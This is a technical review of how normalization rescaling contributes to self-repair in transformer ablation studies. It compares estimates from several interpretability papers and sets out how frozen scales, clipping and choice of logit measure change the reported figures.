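The intervals for the original and the ordinarily fine-tuned model overlap widely, so the table is weak evidence that fine-tuning by itself makes the gap larger.

The gap is the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling, with the sign reversed. For a head with a fixed-scale contribution of f, the formula for zero ablation becomes

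direct effect − f = (1 − S/S') × (logit − f)

In the toy model both sides equal −0.4, so the 49 percent measures the coupling itself. In the LN-free model S' always equals S, so the gap has to be zero. Confirming this is still useful because it rules out other differences between the two calculations, such as a mistake with the biases.

The formula also shows why a figure of 49 percent does not mean that attribution is wrong by half for every head. The gap depends on the scale ratio and the other components' contributions, and hardly at all on the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 12 and removing a head gives a scale ratio of 1.005. If the head contributes 1, its direct effect is 0.945, and the fixed-scale figure is about 6 percent too high. If the head contributes 0.1, its direct effect is about 0.04, and the gap of 0.06 is larger than the effect. Baroni and colleagues chose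 a ratio of averages because they found no consistent proportion between gap and effect across samples.

Most heads contribute strongly on only a few tokens, so an average over all heads and tokens includes many weak contributions. Holding the scale fixed may therefore make little difference to someone who wants only the strongest heads on a prompt. The error matters more when ranking the weaker heads, adding up many small contributions, or comparing contributions with ablation results.

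#### Centring the logits

The 49 percent may include a shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on predictions. The formulas in Baroni and colleagues' paper use the correct token's logit without subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, and rescaling multiplies that average too.

Such a shift can be large enough to reverse the sign of the gap. Suppose the average logit is −30 and the correct token's logit is −18, and removing a head that contributes nothing to any token gives a ratio of 1.02. The correct token's logit falls by 0.36, to −18.36, while the average falls by 0.6, to −30.6. The correct token's lead over the average grows from 12 to 12.24, so the model has become slightly more confident in it. Raw logits therefore show a loss of 0.36, while centred logits show a gain of 0.24. Centring could raise or lower the 49 percent figure for GPT-2 small.

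Rushing and Nanda subtract a plain average, while Gong and colleagues subtract an average weighted by the probabilities from the clean run. Gong and colleagues also weight each token's remaining change by its probability, so tokens with near-zero probability count for little. Both methods remove the common shift.

#### Gradients with a frozen scale

A researcher can also leave the forward run alone and freeze the scale only when computing derivatives. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) includes this step, called Layernorm Freeze. Ordinary gradients include the amplification of the other components when one is removed, so they understate the removed component's importance. Layernorm Freeze avoids this in the same way as the earlier correction by Ali and colleagues. The model's outputs stay the same, and the objection about vectors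 of the wrong length does not apply. But the derivative no longer describes how a small change would affect the real model.

### Frozen denominators in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses the frozen scale as part of a larger method, which graphs all the steps that lead a model to a particular output. The paper applies it to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the neurons of the MLP layers with features, units that tend to stand for a recognizable concept such as a sport or the last digit of a sum. A second network, the cross-layer transcoder, learns these features by reproducing the MLP outputs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

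For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then build a local replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns and the scales (which they call normalization denominators) at their values from the original run. This makes every path from one feature to another linear. The weight of the edge between two features is the first feature's activation times a fixed number for that prompt, and the input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. To find the weights, they run a backward pass that treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators as constants.

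If the normalization denominators were recomputed instead of held fixed, the edges would depend on one another, and the graph would need extra terms for interactions among pairs and larger groups of features.

On the original prompt, the replacement model matches the underlying model exactly in every activation and logit. This doesn't show that freezing the denominators is harmless, because any frozen quantity is correct on the prompt where it was recorded. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges farther away. Testing for harm requires changing something and checking whether both models respond alike.

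They tested this by freezing attention patterns in both models, perturbing a feature in each, and comparing the resulting changes in the stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With each further layer, the directions of the changes became gradually less accurate, while the magnitudes became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators explain the errors in magnitude.

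The algebra is consistent with this suspicion. If a perturbation is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, a live normalization layer divides by a scale that is √2 times larger than the frozen one. Both the old content and the new then reach the next computation at 71 percent of the size they would have in the frozen model. In the real model this happens again at each later layer, while nothing in the replacement model limits the growth. However, the transcoder's own errors also compound across layers, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the discrepancy the denominators cause.

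The graphs are more reliable for deciding which features matter than for predicting how much they matter. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured the change in the features after it. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the measured change.

A graph with frozen denominators cannot show influence that acts through the denominator. Ameisen and colleagues found the exponential growth of the stream's length in their 18-layer model too, and they repeat a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth lets a model overwrite old information. Instead of subtracting what earlier layers wrote, a layer can add a much longer vector, which increases the denominator and so makes the old content smaller after normalization. A feature that does this has no negative edge in the graph to the features it weakens.

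Attention patterns are also frozen, so the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### What to report

A reader can compare two ablation or attribution results only if both studies state the choices that affect the scale. A report on such an experiment should include:

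- the replacement value, with the reference texts for a mean or the source and number of substitutes for resampling;
- whether the scale was live or frozen, at which normalization layers, and on which run it was recorded;
- the distribution of the scale ratio over tokens, not only its average;
- how the tokens were selected, especially if by the size of the component's contribution;
- whether the logits were centred, and with what average;
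- whether the model's blocks are parallel or sequential, and which components come after the ablated one;
- for any percentage error, what it is a percentage of;
- the result with both a live and a frozen scale, if the sign or the ranking of components differs between them.

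## Measuring how much self-repair comes from normalization

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda made the first estimate of how much self-repair comes from normalization, around 30 percent. They used ordinary text instead of a single task such as indirect object identification. The number is easy to misread because the paper applies it to two different quantities and because it depends heavily on how they averaged.

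### The procedure

The study covers seven models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. The text came from The Pile, which is also the Pythia models' training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the unmodified text. At every token, record the logit of the correct next token and each head's fixed-scale contribution to it.
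2. Resample-ablate one head and record the new logit. Do this for every head separately.
3. For each head, keep only the 2 percent of tokens where its original contribution was largest.
4. Subtract the change in the head's own contribution from the change in the logit. The result is the self-repair.
5. Subtract the changes in the fixed-scale contributions of all later heads and MLP layers, and assign whatever remains to the final normalization scale.

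Rushing and Nanda used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. The filter in the third step reduces a million tokens to 20,000 per head. Without it, an average would mostly describe tokens where the head contributed little to the prediction.

The last step works because, with every component's change counted at the original scale, only the change in scale can explain the rest:

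self-repair = changes in later heads + changes in later MLP layers + remainder

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 1, and the substitute output contributes nothing. After the ablation, later heads contribute 0.1 more than before, later MLP layers contribute 0.2 more, and the scale ratio is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × (12 − 1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 11.53. It has fallen by 0.47 instead of 1, so self-repair is 0.53. Of this, 0.30 comes from later components and 0.23 from the change in the final scale.

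Part of the MLP term comes from neurons that normally lower the logit of the token a head supports, and lower it less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. If a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron lowers it by 0.7 in response, ablating the head can remove both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That 0.7 counts toward the MLP term.

Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair, while early layers tended towards downstream breakage. The method suits late heads better because it focuses on heads' direct contributions to the logit. A head that mainly supplies information to other heads may be very important yet contribute almost nothing directly. Rushing and Nanda call this focus a strong limitation of their work.

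Rushing and Nanda plotted the normalization part for six of the seven models and found a significant effect in the later layers. They left out Llama-7B, the only one of the seven that uses RMSNorm. They point out that the algebra is the same for RMSNorm, but the 30 percent figure comes entirely from models with LayerNorm.

### From logits to 30 percent

Rushing and Nanda divided the remainder by the head's original contribution on the same token to get a percentage. In the example above, this gives 0.23/1, or 23 percent.

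The repair through the scale hardly depends on the size of the head's own contribution, which is also the problem with Baroni and colleagues' 49 percent. If the head in the example had contributed only 0.1, with the ratio and the later responses unchanged, the remainder would have been 0.244, or 244 percent of the contribution. With a contribution of −0.1, the figure would be −248 percent. Tokens on which the head contributes almost nothing therefore dominate an average of these percentages. When Rushing and Nanda averaged the raw percentages over all tokens, they needed an axis from −15,000 to 15,000 percent to plot the results.

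They made two changes to get usable numbers. They kept only the top 2 percent of tokens for each head, and they clipped each token's percentage, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 to 100. With these changes, most models' averages centred around 30 percent on many layers. This figure is an approximate level in a plot of many averages, and it has no confidence interval. Because the two published plots differ in both filtering and clipping, a reader can't tell how much each change mattered.

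Clipping can have a large effect, as five invented tokens show.

| Token | Head's contribution | Repair through the scale | Share | Share after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0.5 | −0.40 | −80% | 0% |
| E | 0.1 | 0.30 | 300% | 100% |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.096 | 54% | 30% |

The average share is 54 percent before clipping and 30 percent after. Dividing the average repair by the average contribution, as Baroni and colleagues did for a similar problem, gives only 11 percent. This method gives more weight to tokens where the head contributes more, while the other two weight tokens A and E equally.

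Clipping can also make rescaling appear to have an effect when its average effect is zero. If rescaling restored 60 percent of a head's contribution on half the tokens and removed another 60 percent on the other half, the true average would be zero. The clipped average would be 30 percent, because clipping replaces only the negative values with zero.

Rushing and Nanda mention another possible reading of their result, that in 30 percent of cases the repair through the scale is larger than the head's entire contribution. This would be exactly right if 30 percent of the tokens reached the cap and the rest were clipped to zero. If any other tokens have a share above zero, fewer than 30 percent can be at the cap, since 30 percent at the cap would already produce the whole average. The 30 percent is therefore best taken as an upper limit. In the table, one token in five is at the cap. Rushing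 and Nanda describe the figure as directional, meaning that it shows the effect exists and is not negligible, but does not measure it precisely.

#### A share of the contribution or of the self-repair

The paper is inconsistent about what the 30 percent is a share of. The results and the appendix give it as a share of the head's contribution, but the list of key findings and the discussion give it as a share of self-repair. The discussion also gives it as an upper limit, "up to around 30%".

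The scale's share of the head's contribution differs from its share of the self-repair. In the running example, the remainder of 0.23 is 23 percent of the head's contribution but 43 percent of the self-repair. The two percentages agree only when self-repair is complete, and one of the paper's main findings is that it usually isn't. If the logit only partly recovers, and later components and the scale both help to restore it, the scale's share of the self-repair must be larger than its share of the contribution. For a last-layer head in a Pythia model, the scale's share of the self-repair is 100 percent, because nothing else can respond.

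The calculation that Rushing and Nanda describe supports only the first reading, about 30 percent of the head's contribution. Quoting the figure as "30 percent of self-repair is due to LayerNorm" probably understates normalization's share for many late heads, although the published averages aren't enough to convert one percentage into the other.

### Variation across tokens and heads

To show how uneven self-repair is, Rushing and Nanda picked four heads of Pythia-410M and plotted each head's contribution against the change in the logit when that head was ablated, on 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, appear self-repaired on average, but the effect varies widely from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeds the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head makes the correct token more likely.

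For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, a head's contribution is not clearly related to the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda found this surprising for L20H14, which does contribute significantly, and suggest that some heads may be almost fully repaired. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation when they ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda did not get the cleaner results they had hoped for from ablating a single head.

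L23H1 is informative about normalization because it is in the last of the model's 24 parallel blocks, so no later head or MLP can respond to its removal. The scatter must therefore come from changes in the final scale and from whatever the substitute outputs contributed. Together, these are large enough to hide the relation between the head's contribution and the effect of removing it.

The substitutes probably add noise for the other heads too. Averaging over 20,000 tokens removes most of this noise from a head's mean, but not from the result on any one token.

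Heads within the same layer also differ greatly in how much of their contribution normalization restores, and a layer average hides this variation. The 30 percent figure is therefore a poor correction factor for individual heads. A researcher who ablates a head and measures an effect of 0.7 can't assume that the head contributed 1.

### What the remainder includes and leaves out

Rushing and Nanda obtained the normalization part by subtraction, so any error in the other terms ends up in it. But one can also calculate it directly. Leaving the biases aside, the new logit is the sum of all the changed contributions multiplied by S/S', which gives

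remainder = (S/S' − 1) × (old logit + all changes in fixed-scale contributions) = (1 − S'/S) × new logit

In the running example, (1 − 1/1.02) × 11.53 = 0.23, as before. This calculation is an easy check on the subtraction because it needs only the two scales and the logit from the ablated run. If the two results disagree, the analysis probably omits a component or treats the biases incorrectly.

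The formula also shows that the remainder depends on what the researcher measures. Rushing and Nanda used the centred logit of the correct token, which can be 10 or more. The gap between two plausible tokens is smaller, so the same scale ratio changes it by less and normalization looks less important. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues, who measured the gap between two names in 2026, never found a remainder above 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL.

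#### Responses that act through the final scale

The remainder accurately measures how the change in the final scale affected the logit, but it doesn't establish why the scale changed. S' comes from the ablated run, where later components have also changed their outputs, and those outputs are part of the stream whose length determines S'.

For any head with other components after it, the remainder can include active responses from those components. Suppose removing the head's vector would by itself give a scale ratio of 1.01, and a later MLP then adds a shorter vector than usual, which raises the ratio to 1.02. The accounting attributes the whole increase to normalization, although the MLP caused about half of it. Confidence neurons act on the output in this way.

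To find the scale ratio that would follow from the replacement alone, one can take the final stream from the original run, replace only the ablated head's output in it, and recompute the scale.

#### Rescaling at intermediate layers

The accounting has a larger gap in the other direction, because it isolates only the last normalization layer and most heads have many others after them. For example, a head in the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks has 14 normalization layers after it: one in its own block, 12 in the next six blocks, and the last one. Ablating the head can change the scale at all 14.

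When a head is removed, a later component's contribution can change because its input was rescaled or because the head's content is missing. The accounting does not separate these two effects, so a later MLP that only received an amplified input looks the same as one that took over the removed head's function.

This could make the total role of normalization larger or smaller than the remainder. In the running example, the later MLP layers contributed 0.2 more after the ablation. If the amplified inputs caused 0.1 of that and the missing content caused the other 0.1, normalization would account for 0.33 of the 0.53 logits of self-repair. But if the amplified inputs lowered the MLPs' contribution by 0.1 and the missing content raised it by 0.3, normalization would account for only 0.13, even though the remainder is 0.23 in both cases.

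This problem affects all heads except last-layer heads in parallel models. Avoiding it would require comparing an ordinary ablation with a run in which the intermediate scales are frozen but the final one can change, and Rushing and Nanda don't report that comparison. The closest evidence comes from Gong and colleagues, who froze all the scales and found that the backup name mover heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance. Most of that growth evidently did not depend on rescaling at any layer. Because they froze the intermediate and final scales together, we don't know how the other 20 percent divides between them. They also studied only eight heads on one task, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

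#### Cancelling responses

The terms for later heads and MLP layers are net sums, so percentages based on them can hide changes that cancel. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60 percent of the neurons in the final MLP layer barely change after an ablation. The other 40 percent change by small amounts that largely cancel, though the sum of their absolute values is not negligible.

Suppose later heads restore 0.5 logits, later MLPs remove 0.4, and the normalization scale restores 0.3. Total self-repair is 0.4 logits, so the scale accounts for 75 percent of it, even though it is the smallest of the three effects. A high normalization share can therefore mean that later components respond little, or that they respond strongly in opposite directions. Reporting each term in logits distinguishes the two cases.

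### A side effect and not a learned defence

Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. They concluded that the repair through the scale is a side effect of ablation, which fits how the normalization layer works. The layer divides by the scale on every input, whether or not a head has been removed, so the same amplification would happen in a network that was never damaged during training.

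The case for this is strongest for last-layer heads in the Pythia models, where no other component can take part. It is less certain for earlier heads, because later components can influence the final scale. Training also contributes to the effect in all cases, because it determines how long each component's output is and how closely it aligns with the residual stream. The size of the amplification therefore depends on the particular trained model, though this doesn't make the amplification a defence against damage.

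Rushing and Nanda don't extend the conclusion to self-repair in general. Anti-erasure and the backup heads, for example, involve real changes in what later components output.

They consider imperfect self-repair manageable when a researcher is searching for the circuit behind a behaviour. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones the researcher selects. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. The head in the running example contributes 1 logit, so it would pass a cut-off of 0.8. But if only the final scale responded to its removal, the logit would fall by about 0.78, and the head would be left out of the circuit.

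## Testing whether an apparent compensation is only rescaling

Rushing and Nanda worked with ordinary text, where a head's role can change from one token to the next. Three studies from 2026 used narrow tasks, which make it clearer what the ablated components do and which later components might compensate for them. One study accounted for every change in the output, a second tested predictions that would hold if the compensation were only rescaling, and a third froze the scale. In all three, rescaling explained only a small part of the compensation.

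### Accounting for the recovered logits

Gupta and colleagues published the most detailed accounting in November 2026. After zeroing the heads that retrieve the right name in indirect object identification, they split the self-repair, measured on the difference between the two names' logits, into three terms:

self-repair = release of suppression + backup response + normalization

The release comes from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name and suppress it less once retrieval heads are removed. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, including the retrieval heads that are still active. Normalization accounts for the remaining change.

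In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 logits came from the suppressing heads, which normally subtract 0.41 logits and now subtracted less, and 0.51 came from the backup response. That leaves about 0.14 logits, or 14 percent of the self-repair, for normalization.

The normalization term peaked at 0.21 logits as Gupta and colleagues removed more heads, then turned slightly negative beyond about 140 heads, where it added to the loss. The term equals (1 − S'/S) times the new logit difference, and the average difference stayed positive even after the largest ablations. A negative term therefore suggests that the final scale had risen above its original value. Removing more heads does not necessarily shorten the residual stream further, because later components also change what they add to it.

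The team repeated the accounting on six Pythia models with 2,000 new prompts. In each model they removed enough retrieval heads to take away about 0.8 logits. The shares below are calculated from their average values in logits.

| Model | Contribution removed | Self-repair | Part from normalization | Share of self-repair | Share of removed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.120 | 14% | 15% |
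| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 1.021 | 0.045 | 4% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.412 | 0.065 | 16% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.009 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 18% | 6% |

Normalization's share of self-repair shows no steady trend with model size. It is highest in the 12B model, but only because the components there repair so little of the damage. Measured in logits, normalization's effect is more than twice as large in the 410M model as in the 12B model. In the three smallest models, self-repair exceeds the contribution removed, so ablation slightly increases the model's preference for the correct name.

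Gupta and colleagues also plotted the split for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RMSNorm. The same three terms account for the gap between expected and observed loss, but the paper gives no number for the normalization term. The size of the effect is therefore less certain in RMSNorm models than in Pythia and GPT-2.

Subtraction alone can't establish that the responding components cause the recovery, so the team also prevented them from responding. After ablating the retrieval heads, they held the main backup heads and the two strongest suppressing heads at their original outputs at the position where the model predicts the name. If the change in scale had caused most of the recovery, this should have made little difference. But in Pythia-410M the loss rose from −0.067 logits to 0.728, close to the full 0.797 that the retrieval heads had contributed. In Pythia-12B it rose from 0.581 to 1.018, more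 than the retrieval heads had contributed. Most of the self-repair in the smaller model therefore depended on a few heads changing their outputs, although the test doesn't isolate normalization exactly, because holding a head fixed also affects later components and the final scale.

### Predictions about sign and size

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues tested for rescaling by identifying effects it could not produce. They asked language models whether factual statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The team replaced the activations of these core neurons with their values on the paired statement. They also tried moving the activations up to four times as far.

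They then measured how much other neurons and small parts of attention heads contributed to the right answer, before and after the swap. Several of these contributions went from negative to positive, which looks like compensation.

If the swap had changed only the final scale, no contribution could have reversed sign or changed by more than |S/S' − 1| times its original size. One can check both limits from the measured ratio and the original contribution, without knowing what the component does.

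The team measured the ratio at the answer position in three of the four models, using 50 pairs of statements for each.

| Model | Statement | Scale ratio after a full swap | Scale ratio at four times the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | True | 1.023 | 1.157 |
| Llama 3 8B | False | 0.992 | 1.032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | True | 0.997 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 2 9B | False | 1.080 | 1.086 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | True | 0.996 | 0.890 |
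| Qwen2.5 7B | False | 1.024 | 0.985 |

The ratios ran from 0.890 to 1.157, so the scale changed, sometimes by more than in a typical single-head ablation. But the contributions changed far more, including reversals of sign, which multiplying by a positive factor cannot produce. On true statements, one Qwen neuron went from lowering the right answer's lead by 2.86 logits to raising it by 4.08. A Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +1.22, and a Llama neuron from −0.04 to +0.17.

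The Qwen neuron also shows how the size limit works. At a ratio of 0.890, rescaling alone would weaken its opposition by 11 percent, or about 0.315 logits. The actual change was 6.94 logits, so rescaling could account for 4.5 percent of it. This was the largest share in the 12 cases Ahmad and colleagues tabulated. In six of the 12, rescaling would have changed the opposition in the wrong direction. For a full swap without the extra strength, the largest share was 0.6 percent.

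On false statements in Gemma, the ratio stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 at every strength, so it can't explain why the same neuron's contribution grew from about 0.62 to 2.73 logits.

These limits apply only to rescaling at the final normalization layer. Ahmad and colleagues leave open the route by which the contributions change.

#### Swapping a signal and deleting it

The 4.5 percent limit does not carry over to ordinary ablation either, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, but a swap replaces the component's vector with another. If δ is the resulting change in the stream,

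|r + δ|² = |r|² + 2 r·δ + |δ|²

In these experiments δ points against the stream's prevailing direction, so the middle term is negative and a weak swap shortens the stream. The last term grows with the square of the swap's strength, so a strong enough swap lengthens the stream. On true statements, the stream lengthened in Gemma and Qwen, where the team altered two neurons at once. In Llama they altered only one, and the stream kept shortening up to the strongest swap. Ahmad and colleagues would still freeze the scale in any version of the experiment that deletes a signal.

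The sign and size tests also work for deletions. Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name mover heads of GPT-2 small and measured what the other heads contributed to the logit difference between the two names. The total contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that of the remaining 133 heads went from −0.77 to +0.39. Each figure uses the scale of its own run, so it includes any amplification by the final layer. Rescaling alone could explain the first change only if the scale fell by about two thirds, and it could not explain the second, because multiplying every contribution by the same positive factor cannot change the sign of the total. The backups' larger contribution must therefore come almost entirely from changes in their own outputs.

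#### Compensation without a switch

Compensation that isn't rescaling may come from parts that were already active, rather than from a dormant backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts opposed the core neurons in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of the core signal, so the opposition weakens when the signal does. Of the 81 parts that could respond to the core neurons, 68 changed roughly linearly as the team varied the signal, and 52 of those changed in the opposite direction to it.

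The backups in GPT-2 small also respond gradually and almost linearly. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the backups' outputs grew by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of opposing response in seven of the ten heads they could test on this task. One team describes the behaviour as recruiting dormant backups and the other as releasing existing opposition, but both sets of data suggest that the heads' outputs really change.

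### Freezing the scale as a control

Gong and colleagues published their own test in July 2026. They search for backup heads using conditional co-ablation, which compares the effect of ablating each head before and after the name movers are removed. To check whether rescaling produced the result, they repeated the ablated runs with the denominators of every normalization layer fixed at their values from the intact run. Using these fixed values without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

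Pairing each of the 8 known backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs. Freezing the scale raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which means the method ranked the backup below the other head in about 18 pairs, down from about 63 with a live scale. Freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, as well as the denominator, gave an AUC of 0.978.

Freezing reduced the backups' average growth by 19 percent, from 0.076 to 0.062. The average for the other heads fell from −0.001 to −0.030, about twice as large a drop, so rescaling could not have created the difference between the groups.

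Gong and colleagues measure growth in the squared size of a logit change. Because the known backups have little effect in the intact model, a 19 percent drop in the squared effect corresponds to a logit change roughly 10 percent smaller. The lost 19 percent is therefore not normalization's share of self-repair.

A live scale may make the ranking less accurate by inflating the scores of heads that already had large effects. If amplification enlarges every head's effect by 2 percent, each squared effect grows by about 4 percent, so subtracting the squared effect before the name movers' removal from the one after gives the largest scores to heads that started with large effects. Dividing the squared effect after removal by the one before gives every head the same 1.04, so the amplification doesn't affect the ranking. Division gave an AUC of 0.984 without freezing anything. This is only suggestive,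 because division also changes the score in other ways, and the two live-scale rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.064).

#### A case in which rescaling does much of the damage

Freezing the scale can also show that normalization made an ablation more harmful. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and so dominate the scale. The study zeroed four of them at the input to every full-attention layer. With the scale left unfrozen, normalization then divided by a much smaller number and amplified all the other entries.

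The smaller model, with 340 million parameters, averaged about 28.9 percent accuracy on four question-answering and information-extraction benchmarks before the deletion. The average fell to 4.5 percent with a live scale, but only to 15.2 percent when the study kept the scale from before the deletion. On SWDE, accuracy fell from 30.5 to 2.3 percent with a live scale, but only to 29.7 percent with the old one. On FDA, it fell from 38.3 to 2.3 percent with a live scale and to 7.0 percent with the old one. Amplification thus caused nearly all of the loss on SWDE but little of it on FDA.

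In a larger model, keeping the old scale made the average worse, at 22.3 percent instead of 28.9. The small shares found for attention heads therefore do not apply to every component. Rescaling can matter much more when the deleted component supplies much of the residual stream's norm, and it can help or hurt depending on the task and model.

### Controls matched for size

Gong and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have produced the same result. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the task, shift in the output distribution and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. Their average AUC was about 0.40 on each of two new sets of prompts, worse than guessing, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the real name movers. The search results therefore depend on which heads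 are removed as well as on how much damage the removal does.

Another comparison from the same paper casts some doubt on one common sign of a backup, a larger output after the ablation. Gong and colleagues picked out five weakly active name-moving heads without using any ablation results, and compared them with other heads in the same layers. After the name movers were removed, the outputs of the five heads grew by 15.9 percent on average, compared with 9.1 percent for the other heads. So more than half of the growth was not specific to the likely backups. Rescaled inputs could cause such general growth, but so could other changes earlier in the network. The five heads differed more clearly from the comparison heads in their contribution to the right name's lead, which rose by 0.187 logits against 0.047.

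Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a more direct control for image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence through a running state. Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output with its average and recorded the resulting change in the residual stream. They then shuffled the entries of that change and added the shuffled vector at the same place. This disturbance had the same length as the original change but no longer matched what the block had computed.

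On 50,000 images, removing a single block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions, so the test can detect the loss of specific content. The test also detected such a loss in MambaVision when Kousar and Zia removed all the attention blocks together. That lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances that kept the same alignment with one another.

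Kousar and Zia also recorded the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes. Rescaling the logits can change the probability of the correct class but not its rank. In the smallest model, the real and shuffled ablations of some late blocks had different effects on that probability but nearly the same effect on the rank. The blocks had therefore changed the model's confidence without reordering the classes. A change in the final scale would do this, but other changes could too. For a language model, the rank of the correct token provides a similar check, as long as the bias terms are small.

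#### Why an equal disturbance can give a different scale

None of these controls matches the ablation's change in scale. In the earlier example, removing a component of length 10 shortened a stream of length 100 to about 98, a scale ratio of 1.02. A shuffled vector of length 10 would usually be nearly perpendicular to the stream, so adding it would lengthen the stream to about 100.5, a ratio of 0.995. The control would therefore slightly shrink the other components' normalized contributions, while the real ablation amplifies them.

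A control that matches the scale keeps the part of the disturbance parallel to the stream and replaces the perpendicular part with a random perpendicular vector of the same length. In the example, the original disturbance and the control both leave a stream of length 98. If the disturbance is at the final layer, any difference between their effects on the logits therefore comes from the content removed, not from the new scale. After an earlier ablation, later components can respond differently in the two runs and change the scale again, so the researcher also has to measure the final ratio in both. Neither Kousar and Zia nor Gong and colleagues ran this control.

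### Why the estimates differ

The 2026 results look much smaller than the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024, but the percentages refer to different things.

| Study | Intervention | Quantity measured | Figure for rescaling | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of one head | Centred logit of the correct token | About 30% | The head's own contribution, clipped for each token |
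| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ablation of several heads | Difference between two logits | 14% in GPT-2 XL, 3–18% in Pythia | Total self-repair |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap of one or two neurons | Difference between true and false answers | At most 4.5% | Change in another component's contribution |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three heads | Squared change in all the logits | 19% | Growth in the backups' ablation effect |

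The type of intervention helps to explain the figure from Ahmad and colleagues, since a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. Several of their measured ratios were below 1, which supports this. But nobody has deleted and swapped the same components and compared the normalization terms, so we don't know how much of the gap it explains. The type of intervention also can't explain why Gupta and colleagues found a small effect, because they used zero ablation, which amplified the remaining components more consistently than resample ablation did in Rushing and Nanda's comparison.

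The quantity measured probably matters more for Gupta and colleagues, because the same scale ratio changes a small logit difference by less than it changes a large centred logit. In Pythia-410M, the difference between the two names was about 4.4 logits after the ablation, so a normalization term of 0.12 implies a ratio of about 1.028. At that ratio, the term for a centred logit of 12 would be about 0.33. Across the six Pythia models, the same calculation gives ratios between 1.003 and 1.028. These ratios are approximate because they combine averages from two sets of prompts, but the highest is above the 1.02 that Rushing and Nanda use as an example. A small normalization term is therefore not enough to conclude that the scale barely changed.

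This effect follows from the algebra, but how much it contributes to the gap between the studies is untested. Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement on intact models to see whether the right name's lead peaks before the last layer. It did in four of the six Pythia models when they subtracted the other name's logit, but in none when they subtracted the average logit of all other tokens. They did not repeat their self-repair accounting with the second measurement.

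The share for Pythia-12B is 18 percent with one denominator and 6 percent with the other. Gupta and colleagues also calculated their figures from averages over prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda computed a percentage for each token, clipped it and then averaged. Nobody has recalculated Rushing and Nanda's 2024 result using Gupta and colleagues' method, so the effect of this difference on the real data is unknown.

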